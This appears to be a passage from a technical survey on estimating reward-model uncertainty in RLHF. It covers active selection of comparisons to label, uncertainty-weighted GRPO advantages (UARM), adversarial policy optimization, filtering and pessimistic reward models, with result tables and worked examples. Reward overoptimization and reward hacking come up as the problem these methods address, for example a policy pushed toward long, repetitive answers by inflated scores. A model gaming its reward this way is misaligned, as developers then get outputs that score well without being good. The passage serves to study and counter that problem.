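Gleave and Irving also tried active learning, in which the developer chooses what to label. The potential savings are large, because labeling 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each takes more than four years of full-time work. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and labeled the one that seemed most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. Three selection rules did no better than choosing at random: taking the comparison whose predicted preference was closest to 50%, taking the one on which the members disagreed most, and taking the one with the answer that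 a randomly picked member scored highest.

One reason is that people disagree on many comparisons near 50%, so a label adds little. Disagreement between members should avoid that problem, and a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the tasks in earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games. But Gleave and Irving suspected that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too alike. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed this by varying the pretraining seed. They add that even two reward models fitted to separate sets of comparisons, as in an experiment by Bai and colleagues, have limited variety if their base models share pretraining data.

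### Choosing answers to label

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had more success with active learning, but not by seeking out uncertainty. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote an answer. An ensemble of small heads estimated each answer's score and uncertainty, and a rule picked two answers. A large language model rated both from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers then updated the heads with the new labels and repeated the process with the next batch of prompts.

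To test each rule, they trained a new reward model and a new policy on the resulting data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the gains over that model, on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and averaged over four other benchmarks for the policy.

| How the rule picks two answers | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
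| The best and worst of all 30 according to the judge | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| The pair with the highest plausible chance that one beats the other | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| The highest and lowest scores in random draws from the estimates | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen model, without a judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than random choice for policies and no better for reward models, consistent with Gleave and Irving's result. The successful rules selected for a large gap in quality between the two answers. Such pairs get clear labels, whereas the label for two good answers is often close to random.

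The two rules that select pairs with a large predicted gap produced better policies from 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs than random selection did from 60,000. Reward models gained less, since they needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset. Active selection reduces labelling but not computing, because 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

The contribution of the uncertainty estimates is unclear because none of the rules chose the largest predicted gap while ignoring uncertainty. Picking the answers the judge rated best and worst also worked well, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the gap itself.

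New labels can correct an error that every head shares if the judge doesn't share it and the rule selects a pair whose label exposes it. Unlike a rule based on disagreement, a rule based on large score gaps does select answers that all the heads overrate, but it pairs them with poor ones. A mediocre answer that all the heads score as excellent will usually still beat a poor one, so the label won't reveal the error. Comparing it with other high-scoring answers would be more informative.

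### Holding the policy back

A developer can also reduce the influence of uncertain answers during policy training. Pan and colleagues do this in GRPO, which scales each answer's score within its group to get the answer's advantage. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8 and a long, repetitive one scores 20, which raises the mean score of the four answers to 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one gets 1.66, so training moves the policy toward the worse answer.

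Their method, UARM, converts the width of each answer's interval into a noise variance Nᵢ. It subtracts the average noise from the variance of the group's scores to get the signal variance S, and then uses

advantage = S / (S + Nᵢ) · (rᵢ − mean) / √S

The scores in the example have a variance of about 44. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the bad answer and 4 for each of the others. The average noise variance is then 28, which leaves S = 16. The bad answer's advantage falls to 0.38, and the good answer's becomes −0.20. Training still favors the bad answer, but its influence is now about twice the good answer's instead of eleven times. The weights cannot reverse an advantage, because the inflated score still counts in full toward the mean.

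The printed formula for the noise also appears to contain a mistake. It divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation, but a normal distribution's 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the noise variance comes out four times too large. S then drops to almost zero whenever the true noise variance exceeds a quarter of the group's variance, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

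AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), trains the policy against an adversary that lowers the rewards within the limits of their estimated uncertainty. The policy and reward model were Llama models with 7 billion parameters, and the gold model was a Llama model with 13 billion. The researchers compared an uncertainty estimate from the single reward model with the spread of scores across three 7-billion-parameter models and across three 3-billion-parameter models. The single-model estimate tracked the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, and did so better than the spread across the three 3-billion-parameter models, which had a similar total size to the single model.

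With a Bayesian linear head, such an adversary has a simple form. Suppose the adversary may replace the fitted weights θ̂ with any θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ b². The worst possible average score for a policy whose answers have average features z̄ is

θ̂ᵀz̄ − b√(z̄ᵀH⁻¹z̄)

This is milder than penalizing each answer separately, because one set of weights has to apply to all of them. If half the answers are one unit longer than usual and half are one unit shorter, the adversary gains nothing from uncertainty about how much length is worth, while separate penalties would lower every score.

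This adversary can also consider rewards that no ensemble member represents. If the comparisons contain little information about length, it can assume that length is worth less than every member estimates. It could therefore guard against some errors that the members share, which taking the minimum of their scores cannot do. It offers little protection when biased labels consistently reward length, because H then implies little uncertainty about the value of length. It also can't consider a reward that rises with length and then levels off, unless the network's features include that pattern. UARM offers even less protection against shared errors, because it gives full weight to any answer with a narrow interval, even if every rater would overrate that answer.

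### Filtering and asking a stronger judge

A developer can also leave uncertain answers out of training instead of penalizing them. Pan and colleagues provide evidence on this use, but only from predicting ratings in fixed datasets. They claim less reward hacking in their abstract but didn't report any policy training. For each method, they selected the half of the test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the method's predictions explained on that half.

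| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Choosing answers by an ensemble's uncertainty helped only a little, while UARM helped considerably more. But the test doesn't separate better uncertainty estimates from better predictions, because a method that predicts ratings more accurately would do well on any half of the answers. Each method also chose different answers. The test ratings came from the same sources as the training ratings, so a bias common to both would not lower any method's result.

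Filtering can remove careless labels if the models confidently contradict them. But when every model has learned the labelers' bias, biased labels look correct and stay in the data. Filtering by disagreement can even strengthen the bias by discarding some of the comparisons that contradict it.

A developer can also send cases on which a reward model is uncertain to a stronger language-model judge, a method by Xu and colleagues that Hahami and colleagues cite. The benefit depends on how well the uncertainty identifies errors. In the earlier test of five preference models, the average verdict was wrong on 24.3% of all comparisons and on 40.6% of the tenth with the largest spread. If a perfect judge decided that tenth, the overall error rate would fall to 20.2%, compared with 21.9% if it decided a random tenth.

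A stronger judge that doesn't share the reward models' errors can correct them, but a rule that sends it only the answers on which the models' scores differ widely will miss those that all the models overrate. The developer would have to send the judge some high-scoring answers as well.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the reward model to be pessimistic, aiming to make a separate uncertainty estimate unnecessary. One way to do this is to lower the scores of answers that a policy favors, as long as the reward model still fits the comparisons. The policy then trains on the lowered scores.

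This can correct some errors that an entire ensemble shares. In the length example, the comparisons include no answer longer than 300 words, so the reward model can lower its score for a 1,000-word answer by 7 points and still fit every comparison just as well. But if labelers consistently prefer confident answers, lowering the scores of those answers makes the fit worse, so the bias remains.

The comparisons also don't show how far to lower scores. The reward model could just as easily lower the score of an excellent 1,000-word answer by 20 points, and the policy would then learn to avoid long answers even where they are needed. The developer has to decide how far scores may fall when the data don't determine them, which amounts to assuming how uncertain the scores are.
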